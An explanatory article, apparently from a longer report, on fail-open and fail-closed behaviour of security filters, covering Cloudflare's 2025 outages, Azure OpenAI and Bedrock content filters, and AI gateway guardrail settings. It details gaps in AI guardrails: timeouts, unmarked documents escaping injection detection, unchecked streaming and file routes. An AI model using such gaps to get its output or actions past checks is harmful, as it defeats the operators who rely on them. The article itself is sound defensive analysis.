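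Exclusions do the same thing on a smaller scale. After a false block, an operator may switch off a rule or exempt one page or field from it. Each exclusion may be sensible, but together they can leave large parts of a site unprotected.

The July release also fixed about 159 rules that had inspected the text in XML documents but not the attributes. In the long-term support versions, the maintainers provide a setting that lets operators turn the new check off while they introduce it gradually. On some older versions of ModSecurity that setting did not work, and on others the new configuration would not load, so operators had to update the firewall and its rules together.

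Amazon's documentation and the CRS team's notices don't include figures on how many WAFs run in detection-only mode or how many rules operators exclude. Operators can check their own sites by sending a harmless request that a rule should block.

### A temporary shield or an excuse not to patch

When someone discloses a flaw in widely used software, WAF vendors often write a rule to block attacks on it until site owners install the fixed version. Supporters of this practice, called virtual patching, point to its speed. One change by a vendor can protect many sites while their owners test the update. AWS's *Document history* lists updates on 4 and 8 December 2025 to the rule group that now includes protection against a serious flaw in React, a tool for building web pages. On 26 August 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) announced emergency rules for two flaws in Next.js, a React-based framework,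 that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Critics worry that owners who have a firewall rule against a known flaw will put off the update that fixes it. The rule blocks requests that look like a known attack, but any request that gets past it can still exploit the flaw. Amazon's React rule uses the Continue setting, so it inspects the request body only up to the size limit. Cloudflare was raising its own limit because of the same React flaw when it had an outage in December 2025. Akhavani and colleagues warn that parsing discrepancies may also leave WAF users falsely believing they are protected against common attacks.

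The vendors do not present their rules as a substitute for patching. In its emergency notice, Cloudflare repeated Next.js's advice to install a patched version. Cloudflare was still investigating whether a WAF rule could "safely and effectively" deal with another Next.js flaw, which let requests bypass a site's own checks.

Both sides can therefore agree that a rule is useful for the first few days. They disagree about what owners do afterwards, and settling that would require comparing how quickly sites with and without a WAF install updates. If an application's supplier no longer issues patches, however, its owner must either rely on the rule, with its size limit, or take the application offline.

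## Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare runs its web application firewall and other filters on servers between websites and their visitors. These servers check each request, answer it from a stored copy of the page if they have one, and otherwise pass it to the website. Cloudflare estimates that about 20% of websites use its services, according to Krebs on Security (2025). In late 2025, faults in two of its filters took many of these sites offline, and Cloudflare then changed what its filters do when they fail.

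### The feature file

On 18 November the fault was in Bot Management, which uses a machine-learning model to score each request from 1 (almost certainly sent by a program) to 99 (almost certainly sent by a person). Customers write rules to block, challenge or allow requests by score. The model bases the score on traits of the request, known as features, which are listed in a file. Because bots change their behaviour often, Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

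Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, traced the fault to the database that supplies the list in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025). At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that each query would run under the account of whoever made it, making one bad query less likely to affect other users. The change also made a second set of tables visible, underneath the ones that queries normally used. The program that builds the feature file requested a table's columns without specifying the database, so it now received columns from both sets and wrote the duplicates into the file.

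Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles every request, reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features. Bot Management was using about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. (Prince also writes that the file doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.) The proxy checked the file against the limit but had no code to handle a file that exceeded it, so it crashed.

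The limit itself was reasonable. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary on the post-mortem, favours explicit limits like this one because breaching them usually produces clearer error messages. It also warns against assuming that the programmer was careless, since Prince does not describe what the programmer was thinking. Someone who knew that the file used less than a third of the limit may have thought the error would never happen.

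Engineers had updated only part of the database by then, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one. Sites recovered and then failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault, so Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time and made an attack seem more likely.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers were not confident that the feature file was the cause until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent an old one to the whole network. Most traffic then recovered, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

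Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* argues that the operators could have copied an older file at any time, and didn't only because they didn't know they needed to. It acknowledges that it was written quickly and with hindsight, but the timeline supports its argument. The operators took about two hours to find the cause, then restored most traffic in less than an hour.

### One fault, several kinds of failure

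Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two responded differently to the bad file. The new proxy failed closed, returning an error page for any traffic that depended on Bot Management. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network monitoring service ThousandEyes, describes a website that normally answered a test request with a challenge to prove that the visitor was human. During the outage, the same request returned only an error, so human visitors could not get in.

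The old proxy kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's *Bot signals*, a documentation page from April 2025, already listed zero as "not computed", and Cloudflare's *Bot scores* now warns that a zero does not mean a request is safe or human. But a rule that compares numbers treats zero like any other score. Because lower scores indicate a more likely bot, a rule that blocks every request scoring below 30 blocks everyone when all scores are zero. If a customer instead blocks only scores of exactly 1, all requests get through, including those from bots.

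A missing verdict could therefore make one site fail closed and another fail open, depending on how each customer had written a rule for normal conditions. Prince reports that customers who blocked bots would have seen many false positives, and that those who did not use the score saw no effect. He does not mention sites that let bots in, whose owners would have had less reason to notice because no visitors would have complained.

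Customers can write a separate rule for a score of zero, but the score alone doesn't show whether the filter failed. Cloudflare also gives a zero to its own internal requests and to requests that another feature, such as a redirect, handled before Bot Management could run. A separate marker for filter failures would let customers set a rule for those failures only.

Cloudflare Access checks the identity of people who open a company's internal applications. Most people who tried to log in through it got an error page and could not reach the application, but those who had already logged in could keep working. Blocking logins is sensible when the check fails, because letting strangers into a payroll system is usually worse than making employees wait.

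Failing closed was less sensible on Cloudflare's own control panel. The login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that tests whether a visitor is human. Turnstile did not load, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings when they most needed to. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, acknowledges that the company's security systems also kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

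Cloudflare's email filter kept delivering messages and returning verdicts, but it had lost a source of information about senders' reputations. As a result, it detected spam less accurately and missed some warning signs about newly registered domains, which raised its miss rate. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.

### Customers who removed the filter

A website's owner can bypass Cloudflare by changing the site's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, so that visitors go straight to the owner's servers. According to Krebs on Security, many customers could not do this on 18 November because they could not reach Cloudflare's control panel, relied on Cloudflare for DNS, or both.

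Other sites managed to leave Cloudflare. ThousandEyes saw the first go at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem, and more followed into the early afternoon. The social network X moved to its own servers at about 13:40 and stayed there until the next day. Network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds because X has servers in fewer places than Cloudflare, but people could use the site again.

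Aaron Turner, a faculty member at IANS Research, told Krebs on Security that several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare during a window of about eight hours. That window was longer than the outage, since Cloudflare restored most traffic after three hours and everything in under six. ThousandEyes found that some sites stayed off Cloudflare for 24 hours or more, perhaps to see whether the repair would hold.

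Because the proxy refused requests instead of passing them on without a bot score, some site owners removed all of Cloudflare's checks. If the proxy had passed the requests on, Cloudflare's firewall could still have checked them for other attacks. At 13:05, Cloudflare's own engineers also worked around the fault by moving Access and an internal data store to an earlier version of the proxy, where the fault did less damage.

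Turner thought some developers might have neglected their own defences because Cloudflare had been stopping common attacks, such as those that put database commands into a web form. Anyone can look up a change in DNS, so a criminal group that had been probing an online shop could have seen that the shop's protection was gone.

Nobody has established how much harm resulted. When Krebs on Security published its article the day after the outage, one company that Turner was working with was still sorting through a huge increase in log entries. Some of that increase may have been harmless, because a site that leaves Cloudflare also receives the ordinary requests that Cloudflare would have answered from stored copies. Neither Krebs on Security nor ThousandEyes reports how many sites left or identifies a break-in that followed. Turner advised the sites to check whether an intruder had got in and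 still had access after the sites returned to Cloudflare.

Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested that organisations also list what they had turned off, for how long, who had approved it and whether anyone planned to reverse it. The last item matters because a forgotten temporary bypass leaves the protection off without anyone noticing.

### The test tool

The outage of 5 December began with Cloudflare's response to the flaw in React that firewall vendors were hurrying to block. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 KB of a request's body in memory for inspection. Applications built with Next.js accept 1 MB by default, so Cloudflare began raising its limit to 1 MB.

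Cloudflare was rolling out this change gradually when its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. They did not need the tool at that moment, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off using a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

The tool relied on a rule whose only action was to run a second set of rules, the ones under test. Cloudflare's engineers had several times used an emergency switch to disable rules that cause problems, but never on a rule of this type. The old proxy correctly skipped the test rules, but then tried to read their results, which didn't exist, and stopped with an error. The bug had been in the code for many years.

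The errors began at 08:47 UTC, according to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025). They affected customers who were on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's ready-made firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, and nearly every request to their sites failed. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and traffic was back to normal by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the errors began. TechInformed lists the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai among the services that users could not reach.

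The new proxy handled the same change without trouble. In November, the new proxy had returned errors while the old one kept running, so finishing the move to the new proxy would have prevented only the December outage.

Before the December outage, Surfing Complexity observed that once a system is fairly reliable, the parts meant to protect it often cause the remaining failures. These parts do more good than harm, but they add complexity. The December outage fits this description even better than November's, since Cloudflare caused it by using an emergency switch on a testing tool while working to block an attack.

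### Fail stale, then open or closed

On the day of the second outage, Cloudflare promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. Under the new policy, a system that receives a configuration it can't read should fail stale, meaning it keeps using the last one that worked. Where that is impossible, Cloudflare has decided case by case whether the system should fail open, as Bot Management does, or fail closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

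Failing stale would have worked well for the November fault. The proxy would have rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one, which is roughly what engineers did by hand three hours later. A feature list five minutes out of date is nearly as good as a new one, so visitors would have reached the sites and most bots would still have received low scores.

Cloudflare's public DNS service, 1.1.1.1, used a related method in May 2026, when the registry for Germany's .de domain published broken security signatures that made millions of domains unreachable. Cloudflare reports that "serve stale", which returns stored answers after they have expired, reduced the impact.

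Running on an old file becomes riskier the longer it continues. Entropic Thoughts asked how long Bot Management could do so before anyone noticed. A three-hour interruption means 36 missed updates, which may not matter much, but after several weeks the filter could be missing new kinds of bot while appearing to work normally. Cloudflare's announcement does not give a maximum age for the old file. A server that has just started may also have no old file to use.

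Failing stale also requires the system to detect that the new configuration is bad. That was easy in November, when the file exceeded a fixed limit. In December, the instruction to switch off the test rules was valid, and the error appeared only when the proxy carried it out.

For Bot Management, Cloudflare considers failing open "a much better outcome than downtime". This is a strong argument for a news site or a blog, where a few hours of extra bots do less harm than a few hours offline. The November outage strengthens the argument, because some customers preferred having no Cloudflare filters at all to staying unreachable.

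The argument is weaker for a shop selling concert tickets, or for a login page where bots try out stolen passwords. Their owners may have bought the service mainly to keep bots out. If Bot Management fails open everywhere at once, every bot operator gets the same opportunity, and an attacker who learned how to cause the failure could create that opportunity at will. (Neither outage was the result of an attack.)

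Letting each customer choose whether a service fails open or closed would answer much of this objection. In its December post-mortem, Cloudflare expected some services to offer this choice, as AWS does for its load balancer. The May announcement does not mention it.

In its December plan, Cloudflare suggested letting traffic through "with a passable classification" if the bot module failed. That would avoid the false blocks that the zeros caused, but like the zeros, it would give unchecked requests what looked like a real result. A customer's rules could not distinguish them from requests that had passed the check.

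The security objection is most serious for the firewall. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes attempts to exploit the React flaw within hours of its disclosure on 3 December. According to Cloudflare's podcast This Week in NET, the attempts averaged more than 4 million an hour over the first 11 days. If spread evenly over time and across Cloudflare's traffic, about 470,000 would have been aimed at the affected sites during the 25-minute second outage.

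That estimate is crude, because attackers do not spread their efforts evenly. The error pages stopped nearly all of those attempts, along with the sites' legitimate visitors. If the proxy had passed all traffic without the firewall, the attempts would have reached the sites, and any site without the React update would have been exposed.

The failure involved only the test rules, which had no effect on customers, so the proxy could have ignored their missing results and applied all the other rules as usual. The smaller the part of a filter that can fail by itself, the less it matters whether that part fails open or closed. Cloudflare does not say in its announcement which way the firewall now fails.

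### Sending out changes gradually

Both faults spread quickly because Cloudflare did not roll out configuration changes gradually, as it does with software. It releases new software first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with free users. Automatic checks can reverse a release that causes problems. Configuration went through a system called Quicksilver, which delivers a new setting to 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

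Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a tool that releases configuration in stages and monitors the results. Cloudflare says a file like the one in November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure. Staged release can also catch a change like the one in December, where the setting is valid and the problem appears only in use. The company has banned the coding shortcut behind the November crash, and AI code reviewers now flag any new use of it.

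The drawback is that if a new rule takes hours to reach every customer, the last ones to receive it may be exposed in the meantime. Cloudflare had deployed protection against the React flaw before the public advisory appeared, and attacks began within hours of the advisory. Cloudflare argues that near-instant changes are rarely necessary, and its new procedure covers most but not all internal configuration changes. It has not published how long an emergency firewall rule now takes to reach the whole network.

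Staged release also depends on what the monitoring measures. Counting error pages easily reveals a filter that fails closed, but not one that fails open, because the pages look normal. In November, monitoring that looked only for errors would have found nothing wrong with the old proxy, although every score the proxy produced was zero. At Cloudflare, each team defines the signs of a successful release for its own service. For a filter, those signs should include the share of requests that received a real verdict.

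The improvement programme caused a third outage, on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and engineers had written a program to remove blocks that customers no longer wanted there. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the program left a field blank when it requested the blocks awaiting deletion. The server treated the blank as a request for all blocks, and the program started deleting them.

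As with the zero scores, software treated a missing value as a meaningful one, though no filter was involved. The program worked through the list in steps, so an engineer could stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total. Full recovery took just over six hours from the start of the incident, partly because the system for quickly restoring an earlier configuration was not yet in use.

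Cloudflare's blog describes seven incidents that affected its services between June 2025 and February 2026. Such a list is a more reliable record of outages than of filtering failures, because a bot filter that failed open for an hour would leave every site online, and the failure might never be listed.

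## Microsoft's Azure OpenAI content filter: a documented choice to fail open

Cloudflare decided that its bot filter should fail open after two outages showed the harm that failing closed could do. Microsoft made the same choice for the filter on the OpenAI models it sells to other companies, and describes that choice in the product's documentation. The service, Azure OpenAI, lets developers send text to these models from their own programs, such as a bank's customer chatbot. It is now part of Foundry, where Microsoft calls the filters guardrails.

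### What the filter examines

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that examine both the prompt sent to the model and the completion it returns. The main classifiers look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Low includes mild depictions in fiction, medium includes bullying and graphic depictions, and high includes extremist material. Microsoft says the default threshold is medium, so the filter blocks medium and high content in prompts and completions and lets low content through.

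Other detectors give a yes or no. One checks prompts by default for prompt attacks, in which a user tries to make the model break its rules. Another compares completions with known texts, such as song lyrics, and a third compares them with published source code.

The filter also does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. An optional detector looks for instructions that an outsider has planted in a document, but the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation says that developers must mark which parts of the prompt are documents. If a developer pastes an email into the prompt without marking it, the detector does not check it.

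### When no verdict comes back

Microsoft tells developers that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has status code 200, the web's standard code for success. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered".

The policy covers both an outage and a missed deadline. The overview doesn't give the deadline, so customers can't tell how long Azure waits for the filter before going ahead without it.

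Microsoft's documentation described this behavior in almost the same words in April 2026 as in October 2024. In June 2026, Microsoft's technical reference still listed an optional error field for anything that "prevented content filtering from completing its evaluation". The field exists for prompts as well as completions, which suggests that a prompt can also reach the model unexamined, although the overview's example shows only an unexamined completion.

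A developer's program can receive four kinds of response:

| What the filter did | Status code | Stated reason for ending | Text returned | Filter results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the prompt | 400 | None | None | An error naming the content filter |
| Blocked the completion | 200 | `content_filter` | Usually none | Sometimes the category that caused the block |
| Passed the completion | 200 | `stop` or `length` | All of it | A grade for each category, or nothing |
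| Did not examine the completion | 200 | `stop` or `length` | All of it | An error object |

`stop` means that the model finished its answer, and `length` means that it reached the maximum length. A program that checks only the status code treats the last three rows alike. It will probably have trouble with a blocked completion, because the text is missing. But an answer the filter didn't check has the same status code and reason for ending as a safe one, and all its text is present, so the program displays it.

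Microsoft therefore advises developers to check the `finish_reason` field, which shows whether the filter blocked the completion, and to check that there is no error object, which shows that the filter ran.

The second check works by exclusion, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because the program shows every answer unless it finds an error. A safer program would show an answer only if it found a grade for each of the four harms. That was impossible in versions of the service that return no grades for text that passes. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, version 2024-02-01 and the later preview versions always return grades. The technical reference still marks the grades as optional, so developers need to find out which ones their own setup normally returns.

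### Two reports from developers

The difference between the two kinds of check mattered in a case from January 2025. *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, a post by henry_coding101 (2025) on Microsoft's community forum, describes adding a Cantonese term for self-harm to a custom blocklist after the classifiers missed it. (Microsoft trained and tested the harm classifiers in eight languages, including Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others.) The blocklist stopped prompts containing the term, but a completion containing it came back in full.

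The response showed that Azure had graded the prompt as safe in all four categories but had not filtered the completion. The error appeared in a field called `content_filter_result`, the name used in Microsoft's 2024 documentation. In its 2026 documentation, Microsoft tells developers to check `content_filter_results`, with an "s", which was present in the response but empty.

A program that followed the 2026 advice would have looked in the empty field, found no error and displayed the answer, while a program that required grades would have withheld it. Microsoft may have moved the error since then, but a developer can't safely assume so without testing. The error's code is a number in the technical reference but text in the published example, so a program that looks for the error should test whether it is present, not whether it has a particular code.

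The developer wrote in the title that the error "always" appeared, so this was probably not a brief outage. The blocklist may have caused the error, but nobody in the thread established that. Other users suggested checking the settings or trying again, and Microsoft did not reply there. The unfiltered answer happened to be harmless, because it gave the term the wrong meaning and described clapping.

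In an earlier thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a developer described a script that had worked the day before but started getting empty answers from GPT-4 in January 2024, with the same error and no filter results for the prompt either. The response was listed as having 1,192 tokens (pieces of words) of output, but it contained no text or tool call. Another user stopped the problem by removing the tools from the request, and a third had been seeing the error for four days.

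No harmful content could have got through in this case, because the developers received no answers at all. People noticed the problem because they were missing answers, and one developer had to point out that the message seemed to mean there had been no filtering.

Two forum threads can't show how often Azure skips filtering, and Microsoft's overview gives no figure. Customers can measure the rate on their own traffic by counting the responses without a filter verdict. They should count tool calls, long answers and each language separately, since failures may be more common in some of them.

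### Text released before the verdict

Many applications stream answers, displaying the text while the model is still generating it. This raises the question of how much text a filter should hold back. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes.

In the default mode, Azure collects part of the answer, runs the filter on it and releases it if it passes, so the answer appears in slightly delayed blocks. In the other mode, called Asynchronous Filter, Azure releases each word immediately and runs the filter alongside. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the stream and sends a signal. Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

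A thousand characters is about 170 words of English. If a model writes 400 characters a second, that text appears in two and a half seconds. Someone who reads four words a second will have read about ten words by then, but the rest is already on the screen and stays there unless the application removes it. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers build in a way to remove it.

In Microsoft's own sample, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and Azure sends about 990 characters of the answer before the signal arrives. Azure sends two filter results for that text. The first rates it safe for all four harms, and only the second flags it as matching protected material. A program that treated the first result as final would have cleared the text too early.

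In another of Microsoft's samples, the message that the model has finished arrives before the last filter result, so a program that stops reading at that message would miss that result.

The delay matters more if a program acts on the text. Suppose an application sends customers text messages that a model writes, each as soon as it is complete. A threatening message of 160 characters, and the next five or six messages, could reach a customer's phone before the filter's signal arrives, and deleting the words from a screen would not help. The application could wait to send anything until the stream has closed without a violation, but that would lose the speed that was the reason for choosing the asynchronous mode, so the default mode makes more sense for actions.

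Microsoft recommends the default for cases such as customer chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. By April 2026 both modes were generally available to all customers. It is unclear when the asynchronous mode became available to everyone. Microsoft's *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters*, from September 2024 or earlier, described it as open to all customers, but the October 2024 documentation still described it as a preview for approved customers only.

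*Azure OpenAI Slow To Stream*, a help page for AI SDK, a toolkit used to build AI applications, reports that some users fixed slow, blocky streaming by switching to the Asynchronous Filter. The page also offers a function that displays each block word by word. The result looks much the same, but no text appears before the filter has examined it, though the delay remains.

### Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails

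Amazon offers nearly the same choice in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which Bedrock Guardrails scans each portion of the answer before sending it. In the asynchronous mode, Guardrails sends text immediately, scans it in the background and blocks the rest of the answer once it finds a problem.

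AWS's description of the asynchronous mode gives no limit like Microsoft's 1,000 characters on how much text may be sent before it is checked. AWS also warns that this mode can't mask sensitive information. Masking a customer's account number, for example, requires holding the text back long enough to find it.

For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the guardrail to run every 50 characters unless the developer chooses a longer interval. At the default, a 3,000-character answer would need about 60 checks. A longer interval means fewer checks but makes the answer arrive in larger pieces.

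Bedrock also has a check that a program can call without calling a model. By default, a customer can make 1,500 of these calls a minute in each region, according to AWS's *Quotas*, and a program that exceeds its quota gets an error. Even a sudden burst below the quota may cause one. Unlike Azure's response, this error doesn't include a model's answer, so the program can't mistake it for a success. The software that made the call determines what happens next. MuleSoft's gateway, for example, rejects the request unless an operator has chosen to let it through.

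This applies only to the separate check. It doesn't show whether an ordinary Bedrock request would fail or go ahead if its attached guardrail were down, so it would be wrong to conclude that Bedrock, unlike Azure, fails closed.

### Whose decision is it?

There is a good case for Microsoft's default. The same filter serves many unrelated applications, most of which handle harmless text. If Azure failed closed, a fault in the filter could stop a hospital's note-taking software and a programmer's coding assistant at the same time. The models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, so the filter is a second layer of protection.

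Failing open with a warning also lets the customer decide whether to use the answer, at least when the whole answer arrives at once. If the filter returns no verdict, the customer's program can withhold the answer and try again, or show it and log the missing verdict if little is at stake. If Azure returned only an error, customers willing to accept the risk could not get the answer.

But customers can decide how to handle a filter failure only if they know it can happen. The warning is inside a response that otherwise looks normal, and a developer who has never seen the filter fail may not write code to check for it. *Content streaming* makes this oversight more likely. It describes text in the default mode as "fully vetted" before release and recommends that mode where "maximum safety and compliance are required", without mentioning the exception for a failed filter. A developer at a bank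 could reasonably read that as a guarantee that all output has been filtered.

Whether the customer should decide depends on whom the filter is meant to protect. The bank can judge for itself the risk of being embarrassed by a chatbot that insults someone. But if the filter is also meant to stop customers from using the model to produce threats or extremist material, leaving the decision to them makes little sense, because a customer who wants such material has no reason to withhold an answer the filter hasn't checked.

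Microsoft's own rules point to the second purpose as well as the first. Customers must apply for Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off, yet when the filter fails, customers without approval can receive unfiltered text. Microsoft also monitors the service for misuse, which may catch some of this, but only after the text has gone out.

As with Cloudflare's filters, a setting for each customer would resolve much of the disagreement. The bank could then fail closed without relying on its programmers to find and handle the error. Microsoft's guardrail settings cover which risks to look for, how severe the content must be, where to check and what to do when the filter finds something, but not what to do when it gives no verdict.

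Until such a setting exists, developers have to write and test this part themselves. Microsoft suggests sending a prompt that the filter should block, to confirm that the safety policies are active. This reveals an occasional failure only if one happens during the test. To test how the program handles such a failure, a developer can feed it one made-up response containing the error object and another with no filter results, and check that it displays neither.

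## AI gateways: timeouts and the setting that decides what happens next

An AI gateway is a program that relays requests and answers between an organisation's applications and the AI models they use. It passes each request to one or more guardrail services and then to a model, and it can also have guardrails check the answer before returning it to the application.

Azure's content filter is built into the model service, so Microsoft decided what happens when the filter fails. With a gateway, the organisation running it usually makes that choice in a configuration file. But a call to a guardrail can fail in several ways, and one setting may not cover them all.

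### One call from start to finish

Suppose a bank's chatbot uses LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, with a guardrail that looks for card numbers in customers' messages. According to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, the gateway extracts the text and sends it to the guardrail, which returns one of three decisions: block the request, let it through unchanged, or let it through with changes, such as a placeholder in place of the card number.

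Text extraction can also fail. LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* release note describes a fix for text guardrails that had been scanning an empty payload on one of the gateway's routes. The guardrails had no text to check, so those requests probably passed.

Next, LiteLLM tries to connect to the guardrail, but the connection fails if the service is down. When it can't connect, LiteLLM doesn't retry, because the service rarely recovers within the same request. Once connected, it waits for an answer until a deadline. If the deadline passes or the connection breaks, LiteLLM can send the check again, up to five times if the operator allows it. It doesn't retry if the guardrail returns an error code.

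Each retry gets the full deadline again, so the longest wait is the deadline multiplied by the number of attempts. With a five-second deadline, that is 10 seconds with one retry and 30 with five. A retry helps if the first delay was a one-off but not if the text itself is slow to process, and it adds work for a guardrail that may already be overloaded.

LiteLLM must then parse the reply, and *fix* (Harshit28j, 2026), a change to LiteLLM's code, deals with replies it can't parse. Presidio, which detects personal data, sometimes returned a plain error message instead of the list of findings LiteLLM expected, causing an error in LiteLLM. The first version of the fix would have logged a warning and treated the reply as an empty list, as if Presidio had found nothing. An automated code reviewer pointed out that this could silently disable blocking. In the final version, LiteLLM raises an error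 if the operator has set up protection for personal data.

A guardrail can fail and still return a well-formed reply. The company Fiddler's guardrail for LiteLLM looks for personal data and for secrets such as passwords. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* explains that if a detector crashes or times out, Fiddler still returns an HTTP success code, so LiteLLM can't detect the failure. By default, Fiddler also returns the verdict it would give if it had found no problems in the text. The zero scores in Cloudflare's November outage caused a similar problem, because customers' rules treated them as real results.

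Fiddler keeps this default for compatibility with older installations and advises security-sensitive customers to change it. For those who don't, the outcome of a slow check may depend on which deadline expires first. Fiddler's default deadline is 12 seconds. If LiteLLM waits five seconds, it treats a slow check as a timeout and, by default, blocks the request. If it waits 20 seconds, Fiddler's deadline expires first, and its answer lets the request through unexamined. An operator who raised LiteLLM's deadline to avoid blocking harmless requests would make the system fail open for slow checks without changing either failure setting.

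### What the failure settings cover

In 2026 LiteLLM added a setting that controls what happens when it can't reach a guardrail. The setting covers network errors, timeouts and the error codes 502, 503 and 504, which an intermediate server returns when it can't get an answer from the guardrail. By default, LiteLLM fails closed in these cases.

A second setting covers all errors, including malformed replies, and also fails closed by default. If the bank set only the first setting to fail open, customers could keep using the chatbot during a guardrail outage, but LiteLLM would still block a message if the guardrail's reply was malformed. If the bank set the second to fail open, messages would bypass the guardrail after any failure, and only a valid "block" verdict would stop one. LiteLLM's developers recommend this only where availability matters more than security. The gateway logs each bypass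 at the critical level, so operators can set an alert.

These defaults apply to LiteLLM's general-purpose guardrail connection, but its connections to particular products have their own. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* lists defaults of failing open and a 30-second deadline, while LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* lists defaults of failing closed when the service is unavailable and a 10-second deadline. A company that switched between them would therefore also change what happens in an outage, unless it set the option itself.

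Cisco also distinguishes the two kinds of failure in DefenseClaw, its guardrail for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, DefenseClaw fails open by default both when an agent can't reach it and when it returns a malformed reply. Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool because a helper program is restarting is worse than a brief gap in inspection.

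That argument is weaker for malformed replies, which Cisco says probably indicate a misconfiguration, because a misconfiguration can last until somebody notices it, while a restart ends by itself. Cisco acknowledges that failing closed would make the problem impossible to ignore, but still recommends failing open with a warning for developers' laptops and ordinary production systems. For production systems that it labels "strict", it recommends blocking after a malformed reply but letting actions through when DefenseClaw is unreachable. It recommends failing closed in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers.

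DefenseClaw's configuration can also contain an older setting called `fail_mode`, which defaults to "closed" but has no effect on these checks. Someone reviewing the file could easily conclude that the system fails closed.

Mend's *Error handling*, the documentation for a guardrail library, uses "fail-safe" as locksmiths do, to describe a default that lets the request continue after a check fails.

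TrueFoundry, another gateway company, uses clearer names. Its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* lists three modes. "Enforce" blocks a request if the guardrail finds a violation or has an error. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets the request through after an error. "Audit" only logs violations and lets everything through. TrueFoundry advises customers to start with Audit, move to the second mode once the results look right, and use Enforce when they need strict compliance. A customer who stops at the second step has a system that fails open, as the mode's name indicates.

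API7's AISIX gateway switched from failing open to failing closed by default in version 0.11.0, according to its documentation page *Guardrail Behavior*. The setting applies when a guardrail service doesn't respond or when the gateway can't read the content, such as a request body it can't parse. Most guardrails have separate settings for requests and answers, so an operator can block unchecked requests but release unchecked answers, or the reverse.

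AISIX has two built-in guardrails, for keywords and personal data, that never call an outside service. Setting them to fail open did nothing in earlier versions, but after an upgrade the same setting makes them let unreadable requests through. API7 advises operators to review this setting in their configuration before upgrading.

### Traffic that the guardrail never receives

A failure setting matters only if the gateway calls the guardrail. AISIX runs no guardrails when applications upload or download files through its file routes, regardless of the operator's settings. A guardrail may block a chat message that contains confidential text, but the same text in an uploaded file leaves the gateway unchanged. AISIX's usage records don't flag the missing check. *Guardrail Behavior* tells operators who need to screen files to do it before the files reach the gateway.

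In AISIX, an operator must also attach a guardrail to a target such as a model, a team or the whole environment. *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, a page from API7's documentation for version 1.11.0, explains that a guardrail with no attachments is valid but inspects no traffic. Deleting the last attachment therefore switches the guardrail off. The control panel labels the guardrail "Not attached", and the gateway logs a single warning.

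A guardrail attached to a model can also miss some of the requests that model handles. AISIX can combine several models into a group and choose one of them for each request. The guardrail runs when an application asks for the model by name, but not when the application asks for the group and AISIX chooses that model. To cover those requests, the operator has to attach the guardrail to the group.

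Output guardrails on TrueFoundry's gateway need the complete text, so they don't run on streamed answers. A developer who turns on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster also turns off every check on its answers. AISIX holds back streamed text until a blocking guardrail has checked it. If a stream contains nothing the guardrail can read, AISIX blocks it even when the operator has chosen to fail open.

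AISIX's records can show some of these problems. For each request, the gateway records which guardrails applied and the reason for the first bypass, if any. Its performance data also distinguishes requests blocked for their content from those blocked because the guardrail was unavailable. Without that distinction, an outage in a system that fails closed would look like a sudden wave of harmful requests.

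### How long guardrails take

A deadline should be long enough for the guardrail to finish its normal work, and guardrails vary widely in speed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared six guardrails for household robots in a simulator. It measured how long each guardrail ran per complete task on harmless instructions, and how often each failed to intervene on harmful instructions disguised in five ways.

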